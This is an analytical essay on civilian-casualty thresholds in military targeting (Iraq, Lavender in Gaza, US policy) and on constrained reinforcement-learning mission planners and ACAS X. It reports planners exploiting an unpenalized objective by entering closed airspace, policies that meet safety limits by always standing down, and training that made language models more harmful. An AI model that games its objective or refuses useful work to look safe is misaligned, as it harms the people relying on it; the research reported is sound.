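The main drawback was delay. When the threshold was zero, the president or the defense secretary had to decide on any strike with even one expected civilian casualty. Adams writes that this could take days when troops had minutes. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that the zero threshold also prolonged the war and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Pentagon dropped thresholds from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful".

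### Estimates and deaths on the ground

The estimate helps only if someone has time to make it properly. In 2003 the United States launched 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, and the four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. A Pentagon source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these strikes because it believed it had too little time.

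For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) made the first systematic ground survey of strikes in Iraq from the air campaign against the Islamic State, which began in 2014. They visited every airstrike site they could identify in three areas of northern Iraq, 103 in all. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images from before and after, and checked each reported death with local officials. They then asked the US-led coalition which strikes were its own, and Air Force analysts matched 30 of the sites to a logged strike within 50 meters.

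| Strikes | Number | Killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 m | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites surveyed | 103 | about 1 in 5 | 75 |
| Coalition's own figures for Iraq | over 14,000 | 89 (0.6%) | 466 |

The rate on the ground was 31 times the official one. This may overstate the gap for the whole campaign, because it compares three built-up areas with all of Iraq, where some strikes hit open country. But the sample also left out western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, Gopal adds that the coalition had unusually good informants in the areas surveyed. The sample included only thirty strikes, so even if it were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8%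 to 39%. The bottom of that range is still 12 times the official rate.

Khan and Gopal found no sign of a nearby Islamic State target in about half of the deadly strikes. A casualty threshold could have done little to prevent those strikes, because the casualty estimate assumes the target has been identified correctly. The coalition mistook the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul for an Islamic State headquarters and destroyed them in a planned strike, killing four members of the family.

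The coalition maintained that its campaign was among the most precise in history. Its former commander, Stephen Townsend, had argued that critics' casualty figures were "vastly inflated" because the critics lacked the coalition's information. But that information had gaps: the log recorded no strike closer than 600 meters to a water plant in Qaiyara, while a coalition video showed a direct hit on the plant. In the Razzo case, the coalition eventually admitted that it had judged the report of civilian deaths credible within weeks, then left the deaths out of its public count through "an administrative oversight". Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not responded publicly to the survey or answered Khan and Gopal about the individual deaths they had documented.

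The survey compares deaths with what the coalition acknowledged afterwards, so it does not test the estimates made beforehand. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, comes closer to testing them. She obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties, of which the military judged 216 credible. In more than half of those 216, one or two civilians entered the target area while the weapon was on its way and were killed. The estimation method excludes such deaths. Khan notes that a wider camera view or more drones might have prevented many of them.

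Other errors were far larger. In March 2017, a strike on two snipers in a Mosul building set off explosives, which the Pentagon said the Islamic State had planted, and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering there. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such measurement was both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differed. Work by two reporters suggests he is right, at least for a sample of strikes. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) draws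 on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and finds that the Pentagon's assessments tend to underestimate it. Often someone knew a detail that would have stopped the attack but had not passed it on.

Some evidence suggests that approval rules affect how many civilians die. In December 2016 the coalition let commanders closer to the front call in strikes. Gopal says that civilian deaths in eastern Mosul rose sharply within about two weeks, before the battle moved to the more crowded west. The intensity of the fighting may explain part of the rise. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower thresholds had coincided with fewer civilian deaths.

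### Lavender and the thresholds in Gaza

*"Lavender"*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that rates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its use on a large scale after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

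If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The real figure depends on what counted as correct. One source said Lavender's training data had included civil defense workers as Hamas operatives. A check using the same loose definition would verify the software without showing that it picked out lawful targets.

The officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported similar limits in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024), after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. On October 7, 2023, an order authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Before the war, officers usually had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, though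 they could sometimes risk five and, rarely, ten or more. The Israeli order moved decisions down the chain of command, unlike the American threshold of zero, which had moved them up. From November, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

Estimates of how many civilians were in a building were crude. According to Abraham's sources, software multiplied the number of people who had lived in a house before the war by the share of the neighborhood's residents thought to remain. The Times found that officers often relied on phone use across a neighborhood instead of watching the building. Gaza had long power cuts and communications blackouts, so a neighborhood with few active phones could still be full of people.

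Even a correct neighborhood total can give a badly wrong figure for one house. Suppose ten houses held ten people each, and half of the 100 residents have fled. The software puts five people in every house. If the remaining 50 have gathered in two houses for safety, each of those holds 25 people and the other eight are empty. The estimate is right on average across the ten houses but too low for the two occupied ones. Strikes would tend to fall on occupied houses because, according to Abraham's sources, another system called "Where's Daddy?" signaled when a marked man had entered his family home. A strike with an estimate of 5 would then put 25 people at risk, above the limit of 20.

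The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently and officers assess proportionality for each strike. In its reply to the Times, it acknowledged that the rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The officers' account and the military's conflict directly on how much checking took place, which matters more than whether Lavender is a database or a prediction system.

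In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. By then Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths, so fighters would make up 17% of the dead. The military said the figures were wrong. The list would miss fighters whom intelligence staff had not identified by name, so the true share is probably higher. The comparison can't show how many of the deaths came from Lavender, from high thresholds or from bad estimates.

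### One hundred strikes under the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 5 and a force carries out 100 strikes with 4 expected deaths each. No strike needs higher approval, but even with accurate estimates, the expected total is 400 deaths. The total is far more predictable than the result of any single strike. If deaths in each strike follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and strikes are independent, the total will very probably be between 360 and 440. With a limit of 20, the expected total for 100 strikes could reach 2,000 deaths without any strike exceeding the limit.

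Proportionality doesn't prevent this either, because commanders apply the rule to each attack separately. If each strike offers enough advantage to justify four deaths, all 100 may be lawful.

A limit on each strike can also increase deaths. Suppose a planner could achieve the same result with one strike expected to kill 6 civilians or with three strikes expected to kill 4 each. Under a threshold of 5, only the single strike needs a general's approval. A commander in a hurry, or software that searches for plans needing no approval, would choose the three strikes and double the expected deaths from 6 to 12.

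### Limiting the total

The obvious remedy is to cap total expected deaths. A cap of 100 would allow 25 of these strikes, at 4 expected deaths each, but somebody must decide which 25. If commanders approve strikes in the order that targets appear, they might use up the cap on 25 strikes with a military advantage of 2 each, for a total of 50. Ten strikes with an advantage of 12 each might come along a month later. Reserving 40 of the 100 expected deaths for those would have raised the total advantage to 15 × 2 + 10 × 12 = 150. A planner can hold back part of the cap by refusing any strike whose advantage per expected death is below a threshold. This threshold is the exchange rate λ from the weighted penalty, now chosen so that the cap lasts. Setting it requires a forecast of future targets, and a wrong forecast either blocks valuable strikes or leaves part of the cap unused.

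Israel briefly had a cumulative limit. The Times reported that an order of October 8, 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The high command dropped the limit two days later. Military officials described it as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, coauthor of the analysis of uncertainty in targeting law, warned that officers might read it as a quota to fill. A daily limit also does little to restrict the total in a long war, since 500 a day would allow strikes to endanger 15,000 civilians in 30 days.

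The effect of a cap also depends on whether estimated deaths or recorded deaths count against it. If commanders use estimates, and the estimates are half the true figures, a cap of 100 permits 200 deaths. If they use deaths found afterwards, somebody must investigate on the ground, and each death recorded reduces the number allowed in the next strike. The people who count the deaths should therefore not work for the commander whose strikes caused them.

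### Adding a margin for uncertainty

A strike expected to kill 4 civilians is within a limit of 5, but under the Poisson model it has a 21% chance of killing more than 5. The real chance may well be higher, because families tend to be killed together. To be 95% sure of no more than 5 deaths, the force would have to limit expected deaths to about 2.6. That would rule out every strike with between 2.6 and 5 expected deaths, including some that might have saved its own troops. And 100 strikes at the lower limit would still kill about 260 civilians on average.

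A margin also helps against a bias that arises even when estimates are right on average. Suppose every proposed strike would kill 6 people, and analysts are equally likely to estimate 4 or 8. Under a threshold of 5, the half of the strikes estimated at 4 go ahead without review. They kill 6 people each, 50% more than predicted, because only underestimated strikes fall below the threshold. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would send all these strikes to a higher authority, but it would also send strikes accurately estimated to kill 4.

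The size of the margin should depend on how inaccurate the estimates are, which can be learned only by comparing them with results. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003, points out that estimates may be too high as well as too low. Where they are too high, better data would let commanders use more force without raising the real risk. Ground investigations cost money and put staff in danger, but they are the only remedy here that could help both civilians and commanders.

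### US policy since 2022

Austin, who had approved Gersten's requests as a general, ordered a new policy as defense secretary. Urizzi, in *United States, The US Plan to Mitigate Civilian Harm in Armed Conflicts*, reproduces the objectives of the resulting action plan of August 2022. They contain no casualty threshold. Instead, the plan addressed several of the failures described above:

- Teams at each operational command would study where civilians live and what they depend on.
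- New procedures would counter misidentification, including the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as confirming what analysts already believe.
- One database would hold reports of civilian harm from the whole department, which had never had one.
- Investigators would follow common rules and use more sources of information.

The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and spread them.

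In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of this into standing policy with an instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, which defined civilian harm as deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Staff also had to consider, as far as practicable, other harm to the services and systems that civilian life depends on. The old casualty estimate would have counted zero for a strike on a power station that killed nobody but shut down a hospital. The broader definition better describes what people lose in war, but it is harder to verify because no single number measures both deaths and the loss of clean water.

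In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, announced cuts outside a list of priorities. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* (Finkelstein, 2025) reported that officials had marked the plan and its center for elimination. More than 160 jobs were at risk, according to The Spokesman-Review, and it was unclear whether Hegseth would also rescind the 2023 instruction.

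Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Killed Civilian Protection Program, Leading to Killing Civilians* quotes former staff who say about 90% of the work has ended. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though it regained "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran. Officials can't close the center without Congress's consent, but the former staff say it exists mostly on paper.

The estimation method has survived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list the casualty worksheet in a course syllabus dated August, and the Department of War published a 2025 edition of its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. US forces can therefore still estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but they have far fewer people to check afterwards whether the estimate was right.

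## A 2026 experiment with safety limits in a learned mission planner

Checking a casualty estimate after a real strike takes investigators on the ground, but software can run a simulated mission hundreds of times and count every broken limit. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) did this with planners for air missions in a commercial wargame, Command: Modern Operations.

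The planners used reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries plans, receives a reward for each result and shifts toward the plans that earn higher rewards. Bagci and colleagues compared seven learning methods. One only maximised the reward, and the other six also had to avoid breaking safety limits in more than 5% of missions.

### Three meanings of "constraint"

A mission in the study breaks a limit if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving one returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. Each mission has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the survival limit. The result is yes or no, so losing all six counts the same as losing one.

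Bagci and colleagues separate three things that planners' builders may mean by a constraint:

- **A limit checkable in advance.** Software can compute from the map whether a planned route crosses closed airspace and remove the plan if it does. This is a hard rule.
- **An average limit.** At most 5% of missions may break a limit, counted across all scenarios together.
- **A limit in every scenario.** At most 5% may do so in each scenario separately. This is a per-situation limit, with each scenario as one kind of situation.

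Fuel and survival depend partly on chance, so no check beforehand can settle them, and the limit has to be a rate.

Most comparisons of constrained learners use the average limit, but some recent work is stricter. *Guardian* (2025) applies a yes-or-no test to each action before the planner may take it, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the limit to hold in every state.

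### One limit, two contexts

In an invented example, a planner faces two equally likely contexts, A and B, and has the same three options in each. The risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. The cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks a limit 10% of the time in B but never in A. Deferring, which means not attacking, earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

| How the 5% limit applies | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Broken limits in A | Broken limits in B |
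|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| On average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 0% | 10% |
| In each context | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| In each context, with too few trials | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

The average rate is (0% + 10%) / 2 = 5%, which the average limit just allows, but all the violations happen in B, at twice the permitted rate. Applying the limit in each context rules out the cautious plan in B and lowers the mean reward to (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55.

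That figure assumes the planner must always choose the same plan in a given context. If it can choose at random in B, with equal odds, between the cautious plan and deferring, the rate there is 5% and the mean reward rises to 0.675. Crews sent out on the cautious plan would still face a 10% risk.

In the last row, the cautious plan is acceptable in A, but the planner has too little evidence to know it.

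### Why 59 trials

Suppose a plan has gone n trials without breaking a limit. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 5%, the run must be so long that a plan with a 5% rate would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The planner therefore needs 59 trials. Nuclear engineers have used the same calculation since the early 1990s, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 299 runs for a failure rate of at most 1%. The number of trials needed without a failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion trials, unless a proof can first rule out failure in nearly all cases.

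If one trial fails, the requirement rises from 59 trials to 93. The test also rejects many good plans. A plan with a true failure rate of 2% gets through 59 trials without a failure only about 30% of the time. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) makes a related criticism of the nuclear version, that repeating the runs can give considerably different results.

For their final tests, Bagci and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If a planner breaks four or fewer limits in 200 missions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is at most 5%. With five to ten, the estimated rate is still within 5%, but the true rate could be higher. They need 16 or more to conclude with the same confidence that the true rate is above 5%. A planner with a true rate of 3% would pass the strict test of four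 or fewer only about 28% of the time.

Running several tests also raises the chance of a false pass. A planner whose true rate is just above 5% in all five scenarios has nearly a 5% chance of passing each test, and so about a 23% chance of passing at least one. This matters to a commander who uses the planner wherever it passed, but not to one who requires a pass in all five. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for buyers who can't inspect a planner's code, and corrects for this problem by requiring a higher confidence level in each test. With five scenarios, the correction would raise the number of clean trials needed in each from 59 to 90.

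### Seven learners

For each mission, a learner chose one of 8,640 complete plans, which included standing down. The reward gave most weight to targets destroyed (0.40) and crewed aircraft surviving (0.35), with small terms for exposure to air defenses, lost drones, fuel and timing.

The unconstrained learner is PPO. Four others limit the average rate at which missions break a safety limit. PPO-Lag applies a weighted penalty and raises the weight whenever too many missions break a limit. PPO-Lag+M does the same and adds a hard rule against planned strike routes through closed airspace. CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each update of the policy. A sixth learner, ASCPO, limits an upper estimate of the rate instead of the average. It never did much better than standing down. Bagci and colleagues had adapted it from tasks with many steps, and they do not attribute its poor results to the published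 method.

The seventh, HardNet-PPO, is their own and aims to stay within the limit in every scenario. Five small neural networks, trained on the missions flown so far, each predict the chance that a plan will break a limit. A plan passes the screen only if the highest of the five predictions is 5% or less, except that standing down always passes. A layer adapted from *HardNet* (2024) then gives every plan that fails the screen a zero probability of being chosen.

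The learner may also try plans that failed the screen, but only while fewer than 5% of its training missions in that scenario have broken a limit. After a mission breaks a limit, the learner tries no such plans for about 20 missions. In the last quarter of training, the learner stops exploring, and the results are used to correct the screen. In one run, 21 of 400 missions in a scenario broke a limit during this period, so the highest predicted risk allowed in that scenario fell from 5% to 1.3%. The layer guarantees only that the planner never picks a plan that failed the screen. A plan that passed may still be dangerous if the predictions are wrong.

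Each learner had 8,000 training missions, spread evenly over five scenarios. Bagci and colleagues trained each learner three times, with a different random seed each time, which produced 21 policies. They tested every policy on 200 new variations of each scenario, or 3,000 test missions per learner. They then repeated the tests with plans sampled at random from each policy instead of each policy's most probable plan. A decision-support system that offers alternatives would show its users sampled plans like these.

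### Results

| Learner | Limit | Mean reward | Deferred | Broken limits, recommended plans | Broken limits, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.686 | 0% | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| PPO-Lag | Average | 0.581 | 27% | 12 | 174 |
| PPO-Lag+M | Average and hard rule | 0.570 | 20% | 203 | 237 |
| CPO | Average | 0.497 | 55% | 50 | 153 |
| FOCOPS | Average | 0.500 | 47% | 12 | 87 |
| ASCPO | Upper estimate | 0.349 | 95% | 25 | 540 |
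| HardNet-PPO | Every scenario | 0.574 | 26% | 16 | 19 |

The broken limits are out of 3,000 missions, and the rewards and deferrals are for recommended plans.

The unconstrained learner broke a limit in 44% of its missions. In 1,000 of those 1,325 missions, an aircraft entered closed airspace. The reward did not penalize this, so even a small gain favored entering. In one scenario, staying out would have lowered the reward by only about 0.035, yet aircraft crossed the boundary in all 600 test missions.

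With an average limit, most recommended plans were acceptable, but two policies behaved as in the invented example. One CPO policy broke limits in 3.4% of its missions, which was within the average limit, but all 34 cases were in a single scenario, where the rate was 17%. One PPO-Lag+M policy broke limits in 3.9% of missions overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario. Another broke a limit in 153 of 200 missions in one scenario, though it also exceeded the average limit. Only half of the training runs with an average limit were within it when training ended. More training might remove some of these failures, but an average limit would still permit them.

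HardNet-PPO broke a limit in at most six of 200 missions in each scenario, an estimated rate of 3% or less. It passed the stricter 95% test in 27 of 30 cases, and the other three were inconclusive. For recommended plans alone, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did about as well. The screen helped mainly in the random draws, where every other learner broke limits in more than 5% of missions in at least one scenario. It also kept broken limits in training to about 4% of missions, compared with 7% to 18% for the learners with an average limit.

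The experiment is good evidence for testing each scenario separately, but weaker evidence for this particular learner, because every comparison rests on three training runs in one simulator. The policies' plans also varied little with the situation. In 72 of the 105 tests of recommended plans, a policy returned the same plan for all 200 variations.

### Harm that an average conceals

An average over time can also hide harm. Suppose a learner's rate of harm alternates between 3% and 7% under a limit of 5%. Many methods adjust their penalty using the running total of the differences from the limit, which stays near zero although half the rounds exceed it. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, count only the excess. In each round, their method picks the smallest penalty weight that brings the estimated harm down to the limit,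 regardless of earlier rounds. In simulations of a small drone and a building's controls, the total excess was six to nine times lower than with older methods, with little or no loss of performance.

One version of the method applies the limit separately in each context. It could be tried on Bagci's missions because they have the same mathematical form, with a single choice in each context. Its guarantee still allows it to exceed the limit somewhat in early rounds, while the estimates are poor.

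Raising the penalty for rare harm may not reduce it. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained language models to carry out ordinary office requests in which acting at once usually works but sometimes does serious damage. Checking first prevents the damage but takes a little extra effort each time. A standard training method, GRPO, made the models less safe. On one benchmark, harm in the dangerous cases rose from 31% to 86% for the model Qwen3-8B. Multiplying the penalties by four or eight did not solve the problem, and harm reached 91% in a version with an adjustable penalty weight.

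The reason is in how GRPO scores attempts. It takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose nine of ten attempts earn about 0 and the tenth causes harm and earns −P. The mean is −0.1P and the standard deviation is 0.3P, so the harmful attempt scores

(−P + 0.1P) / 0.3P = −3

The scaling cancels P, so a designer could penalize a death a thousand times more heavily and the update would hardly change. Dong and colleagues keep the scaling but give the worst attempts exponentially more weight, which cut the harm rate to zero on that benchmark. On their own, harder benchmark, the rate was still 67% after training, down from 92% before.

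Another option is to limit the average of only the worst outcomes, a measure called CVaR that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes as a way to account for rare events. If 95 missions in 100 kill nobody and five kill 20 people each, the mean is one death per mission and the average of the worst 5% is 20. If the limit is instead a cap on the probability of a violation, and failed runs carry little penalty, optimisation may favour causing violations up to that cap. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) prevents this by optimising only the runs that stay within the limits.

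### A perfect record from doing nothing

Bagci and colleagues also tested a rule that always stands down. It broke no limits in 1,000 missions, which no learner could improve on, and earned a reward of 0.34. But the rule chose the same harmless option every time, so its record would be the same whether no acceptable attack existed or the planner had failed to find one.

Planners often failed to find an acceptable plan. The study tested each of the unconstrained learner's three policies in two particularly hard scenarios. In three of the six cases, including at least one in each scenario, the recommended plan destroyed targets and broke no limit in 200 missions, so acceptable plans existed. The learners with limits, excluding ASCPO, found such a plan in only three of their 30 attempts at these scenarios and settled on not attacking in 23.

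HardNet-PPO's training logs show how this happens. In one scenario, one of its three runs attacked 58 times while exploring and broke a limit in 55 of those missions. Another attacked 64 times and broke a limit in 54. Each failure temporarily stopped exploration, and neither run came close to 59 clean trials. The third run found the acceptable plan by chance and kept it. The unconstrained learner had found the same plan only after a period when about two thirds of its missions in that scenario failed.

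Limiting failures during training makes sense when they have serious consequences. In this simulator, a failed mission uses only three or four seconds of computing, so the low count of training failures, which Bagci and colleagues present as an advantage, seems to have been mostly a handicap. They do name better exploration as the main remaining task.

This accounts for nearly all the reward that HardNet-PPO gave up. In the ten cases where it found an effective plan, it earned 0.690 on average, against 0.692 for the unconstrained learner. In another case it attacked in all 200 missions, broke no limits and destroyed nothing, a failure that shows up in neither the violation rate nor the deferral rate.

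Other learners have sacrificed much more reward for safety. In one comparison in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two methods cut violations by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that blocking unsafe actions need not lower the performance a learner eventually reaches. That result applies to unlimited training with a correct filter, while HardNet-PPO had only 8,000 missions and had to learn its filter from them.

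GS and colleagues deal with "safe but useless" policies by counting an unfinished task as a failure. One of their simulated robots broke its safety limit in 2.0% of runs and missed its goal in 5.8%, for a total failure rate of 7.8%, above the 5% maximum. A policy that always stands down would fail every run. But this measure would be dangerous for a planner of attacks, because it would count a refusal as a failure even when no acceptable attack exists. A fairer test would mix scenarios known to have an acceptable plan with others known to have none, and score the planner on telling them apart.

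Standing down was harmless in the study because the safety limits covered only the risks of flying. For a planner that sends ambulances or interceptors, doing nothing can be the most harmful choice.

### A sixth scenario

The 200 test variations moved the targets and defenses within the five scenarios used in training. A sixth scenario would be a harder test, particularly for HardNet-PPO, which has a separate risk threshold for each scenario and would have none for a new one. A person or other software would also have to recognise which scenario a real mission belonged to. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that its safety limits hold only if the software detects and predicts the context accurately enough.

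Safe behavior may carry over to new tasks less well than skill does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky and Slor (2026) trained a simulated quadcopter and a language model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. Slutzky and Slor also prove that, for one class of control problems, the best controller often changes more sharply from task to task when it must be safe.

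A certificate may no longer hold if the sensors get worse, even on a familiar task. One robot policy tested by GS and colleagues failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs. The upper bound of 3.3% was correct for the test conditions and comfortably within their limit. After they added random errors to the policy's observations, at the highest of three noise settings, it failed in 67% of runs. In most of these it did not reach the goal, but the share of runs that broke safety limits also rose from 2% to 15%.

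### What adding civilians would require

Neither the reward nor the limits in Bagci's study account for civilians. The closed-airspace result suggests that a planner may choose a plan that harms civilians for a trivial gain if nothing in its objective penalizes that harm.

Accounting for civilian harm would first require an outcome the simulator can measure. A count of deaths would be more informative than a yes-or-no limit, but it would leave out injuries and the loss of water or power. Civilian harm should probably appear in the reward as well as the limits, as aircrew survival does in the study. With a limit alone, the planner isn't rewarded for choosing a 1% risk over a 4% risk when both are within the limit.

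People would also have to agree on a limit. At 5%, a force could kill civilians in 50 of every 1,000 missions without exceeding it. A limit of one in 1,000 would require 2,995 trials without civilian deaths for each plan in each scenario, which would take about three hours at the simulator's speed. Computing time is therefore not an obstacle to that limit, but the law doesn't specify what the limit should be.

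The hardest requirement is a simulator with realistic civilians. It would have to model where people gather when they flee, who walks into the area after a weapon is released, and how often a supposed military target is a family home. If it left these out, a planner could pass any number of trials and still kill people in ways the simulator can't represent. Validating the simulator would require investigations on the ground, which armed forces have mostly failed to carry out.

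Military staff have begun to work on part of this in exercises without such software. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (Lewis, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-day exercise in Hawaii in February 2025 with 25 participants, mostly from US commands. For each of six invented situations, the participants discussed what a commander would need to know about civilians at every step, from the first statement of intent to the assessment afterwards. Lewis and colleagues call it the first analytic wargame on the subject, although PAX's *Wargame Report* (2022) covers an October 2021 tabletop exercise on protecting civilians in cities. Discussions like these can identify what a simulator should contain, but each is held only once and produces no violation rates.

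## Aircraft collision avoidance as a planner whose safety was checked

Civil aviation has a simulator built from detailed records of real flights, and designers of attack planners have no equivalent. Engineers used it to develop ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The advice comes from a Markov decision process, and researchers have checked versions of ACAS X by both simulation and mathematical proof.

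Its predecessor, TCAS, has been standard on large airliners since the 1990s and follows a long list of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of midair collisions involving passenger jets has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours. TCAS contributed to this decline, along with better radar and air traffic control. But its rules interact in ways that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last revision took nearly six years for a small number of changes.

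### A table solved in advance

The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, advises only on vertical movement, so its core model needs just five state variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of each aircraft (two variables)
- the time until they are closest horizontally
- the advice the pilot is already following

Every second, the system either stays silent or issues an advisory, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe a large penalty for a near collision, a small one for any advisory, and further penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory. A near collision means the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The planner minimises the expected total penalty, so collision avoidance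 is specified here as a weighted penalty.

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision and 0.01 to an advisory, and an advisory cuts the risk of a near collision to a tenth. If the risk without an advisory is p, the expected penalty is p without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.1p with one, so the planner issues an advisory when p is above about 1.1%. Doubling the penalty for an advisory raises that threshold to about 2.2%, and the planner then issues no advisory in an encounter with a 1.5% risk.

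The computer solves the model backwards from the moment of closest approach, when it is clear which states are near collisions. It then works out the best action one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on. In 2012 this took about ten minutes for up to 10 million states and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The aircraft carries the table and looks up the advice in flight. Fixing the advice for every listed state before takeoff makes it much easier to check.

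Sensors don't reveal the exact state, so ACAS X represents its belief as a set of possible states, each with a weight. It averages the costs in the table over that set. In an invented example, the other aircraft is probably above but may be below:

| Action | Cost if it is above (60%) | Cost if it is below (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.188 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.132 |
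| Wait a second | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.050** |

A planner that used only its best estimate, that the other aircraft is above, would tell the pilot to descend. Averaging over the possible positions favors waiting for another measurement. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same behavior in the computed policy, which sometimes delays an alert when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

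### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues revised the costs through nine versions in fifteen months. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. The objective had no term for disruption. The team raised the cost of alerts and added a cost that grows with the gap between the advised vertical speed and the current one. The ninth version issued 50% fewer alerts than TCAS (the paper's abstract gives 59%) and 28% fewer disruptive ones, and it was also safer:

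| Per 100 near collisions that would happen with no system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions it fails to prevent | 1.90 | 0.67 |
| Near collisions it causes | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| **Total, as published** | **3.60** | **1.48** |

The near collisions that the system causes are counterfactual harm, measured against a default of issuing no advisory. A simulator can count them by replaying the same encounter with the system switched off, which nobody can do with a real attack. Near collisions caused by the system make up 55% of those that remain with ACAS X, compared with 45% with TCAS. An objective that penalised counterfactual harm would presumably reduce that share, but it might increase the total number of near collisions.

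The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure and adjusted the penalties for alerts and near collisions until it did. Nobody therefore had to defend the penalties as a moral judgment about how many alerts are justified to prevent one near collision. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, which left room to reduce alerts. A system that plans attacks has no predecessor whose record of civilian deaths everyone accepts as a benchmark.

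### Millions of simulated encounters

Near collisions are too rare for radar records alone to give a reliable rate. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore used nine months of American radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet, and generated millions of encounters from it. The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas and ran stress tests on unlikely but difficult ones.

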